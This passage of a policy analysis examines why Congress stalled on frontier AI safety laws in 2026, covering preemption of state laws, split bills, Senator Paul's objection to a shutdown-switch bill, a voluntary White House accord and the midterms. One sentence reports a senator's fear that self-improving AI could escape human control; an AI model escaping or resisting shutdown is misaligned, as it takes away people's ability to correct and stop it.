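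Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the AI Kill Switch Act, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that it would stop states from dealing with new dangers while Congress remained deadlocked, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose preemption. The three-year limit partly addresses his objection because Congress would have to vote again to extend preemption, but AI companies can release several generations of models in three years.

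Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, liked most of the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrowed its preemption clause. The clause led a natural supporter to oppose the draft as written.

Companies reply that following 50 sets of rules is expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About 94% of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Very few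 of the 131 laws concern frontier models, so the estimate is of little use for judging frontier safety laws.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would preempt state law more narrowly. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws and rules for companies that only use AI. But those three areas are the core of the California and New York laws, so the change did not end the dispute.

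**Attempts to limit state AI laws**

| Date | Proposal | State laws affected | Federal safety rules in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Ban in the defence bill | Not settled | None | Left out |
| Dec 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws the administration considers "onerous" | None | Lawsuits and funding threats; no law repealed |
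| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing models, for three years | Audits, safety frameworks, incident reports | Never introduced as a single bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties in three areas | Audits, safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency orders | In committee |
| Nov 2026 | Trahan's revised outline | Only laws weaker than the federal rules | Expanded reporting and audits | No bill text yet |

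### Too many committees

The Great American AI Act covered research, schools, workers and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena, so Obernolte and Trahan divided it into 11 bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

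Dividing the package probably helped the popular parts and hurt the safety provisions. Few members object to AI research or training for teachers, so a large bill containing these might have passed with the disputed provisions in it. On its own, the FRONTIER Act had nothing to offset objections to its preemption clause. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, after which leaders could recombine the pieces for a House vote in December. But by late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

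Obernolte and Lieu had already tried combining less controversial ideas in the American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April 2026. The bill contains more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast reports that it has not had a markup either.

### Paul's objection

On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he didn't know whether anyone would object. He chose this route because he thought a broader AI bill couldn't pass before the midterms, and probably not in the weeks after them either.

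Kennedy feared that self-improving AI could escape human control. He presented his bill as a compromise between safety and innovation because companies would control the shutdown switch.

Paul objected, which was enough to block the request. According to Anews, he wanted a committee to study the technology first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

Paul's complaint about the procedure was reasonable. Senators normally use unanimous consent for uncontroversial bills, and this one would have passed without a hearing even though it regulated a whole industry. But Kennedy was also right about the risk of delay, since senators had already held nine forums on AI in 2023. The Senate did not vote, so the episode shows only that at least one senator opposed the bill.

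Paul's position is consistent with his 2025 vote against the ban on state laws. In both cases he opposed federal restrictions, first on states and then, in 2026, on companies. He could also obstruct Lieu's Kill Switch Act if it reached the Senate. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record, so it would probably go to the Senate's homeland security committee, which Paul chairs until the new Congress begins.

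### Trump's offer and the White House accord

Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating many federal ones. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework mainly covered children's safety, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, according to AP. It offered little to Democrats who wanted rules on catastrophic risk.

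Jung argues that preemption needs bipartisan compromise even when Republicans control the White House and Congress, mainly because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. Republicans could avoid that rule only by using a budget bill, and they had already failed with one. Blackburn's Senate draft of March 2026 was milder and would override a state law only where it conflicted with the federal one, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

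In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its measures are mostly voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called for "self-policing". The accord has no legal force, so the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

The accord could still affect legislation. Companies that have publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring such audits is unworkable. But Republicans who dislike regulation can point to the accord as evidence that a law is unnecessary. That argument would be more persuasive if the public could see the audits and check whether companies had fixed the problems auditors found.

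### Weighing the explanations

Preemption of state laws best explains why the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act ran into trouble. Critics repeatedly objected to it, including some who praised the bills' safety rules, and Trahan's first major change was to weaken it. But the 2024 bills failed before preemption dominated the debate, and Paul's reported reasons for blocking Kennedy had nothing to do with state laws.

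Senators also blamed a lack of time. When asked about AI legislation in September, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work on elections and the budget and asked the Associated Press, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Time was a problem in December 2024, but it is a weaker excuse for 2026, because the Senate found time in November to advance the bill on energy permitting and data centres. John Thune, who controls the Senate's schedule as majority leader, co-wrote its draft AI safety bill. If he and his colleagues had agreed on a text, he could have brought it to the floor.

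Mark Warner told the same reporters that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". The breach of Hugging Face led to several bills, but it was apparently not serious enough to get one passed. Nobody died, and most voters did not lose access to anything they used. If Warner is right, Congress will act only after a disaster that many people notice, too late for the law to prevent it.

The influence of industry lobbying is hard to measure. Technology companies campaigned for preemption for much of 2025 and 2026, and often lost. They lost the 99–1 vote, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it. Some companies also asked for federal regulation. According to Stanciuc, Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never before seen an industry or a chief executive do that.

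Companies can support regulation in general and still oppose each bill that might pass. Political spending may also influence Congress without leaving a record. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by technology investors and executives, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. A member who fears becoming its next target might decline to sponsor a bill. Lobbying probably helps explain why so many Republicans wanted preemption, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason the shutdown bills stalled.

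Fear of losing to China influences Republican leaders. Speaker Johnson gave it as his reason for rejecting emergency legislation, and Trump used it to justify his order against state laws. The same fear can lead Congress to regulate. In November, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported using the defence bill to limit chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. Members worry that rules for American developers would help China but expect limits on chip sales to hurt it, which makes the chip bills much easier to pass.

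The threat of a veto has mattered least so far, because no frontier safety bill has come close to reaching Trump. The threat may have discouraged Republican leaders from spending time on bills he disliked, and it will matter much more when Democrats control both chambers.

### The last weeks of the 119th Congress

Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January. According to Broadband Breakfast, he said on 9 November that this "can be done in a lame duck session", the period between an election and the start of the next Congress. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post.

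The bill's passage is possible but very unlikely. The House could skip the committee stage by suspending the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. But Speaker Johnson decides which bills are considered this way, and he has shown no sign of choosing this one. In the Senate, Paul or any other member could block unanimous consent again. Thune would then need 60 votes, and opponents could use up about a week of the Senate's time.

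The effective deadline is also earlier than 3 January. If Congress sent Trump a bill after 22 December, the 119th Congress would end before his ten days to sign or veto it were up. He could then block the bill by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so adding the Kill Switch Act to it would solve some of these problems. But the AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe in the November negotiations are about chips, not shutdown powers. Crowell & Moring also thought Congress might restrict chip exports before January.

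### What the midterms changed

In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The poll grouped the two subjects together, so some of these voters may have been concerned about electricity prices rather than loss of control over AI.

Democrats will control the schedule in both chambers from January. Jeffries is set to become Speaker, which makes a House vote on Lieu's bill much more likely. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. Don Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties.

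The new majority could have its own disputes over jurisdiction. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to keep their authority over the subject, according to Lau and colleagues. A panel could consider a bill like the original Great American AI Act as a whole. Without one, the sponsors may have to divide their bill again.

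Democrats will still need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, if every member voted and all the Democrats supported the override. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. He may make exceptions, particularly for a bill with support from Republicans and the companies that signed his accord. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that he would not want to veto.

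The growing number of state laws gives them something to bargain with. Democrats gained six governorships in November, so more states are likely to regulate AI. Companies facing many different state rules have more reason to accept federal rules, but only if the federal rules replace some of the state ones. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that pressure from the states was one reason she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

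Trahan's outline of 19 November gives companies much less than the original FRONTIER Act. It would make the federal rules a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. Lieu says he would reject a federal ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure with a similar floor.

A federal floor is easy to apply when two laws differ in only one way. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would override California's 15 days, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. For example, a state might give companies 15 days to report but cover many more kinds of incident. Comparing the laws clause by clause would keep the state's longer list but replace its deadline, so companies would have to follow parts of both laws. Comparing them as a whole would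 require someone to decide which law protects people better overall, and companies would probably sue over the decision.

Trahan could reduce this uncertainty by naming an agency to make the comparison and listing the state provisions that would survive. But keeping more state rules gives companies less reason to support the bill and may make it harder to find the four Republican senators.
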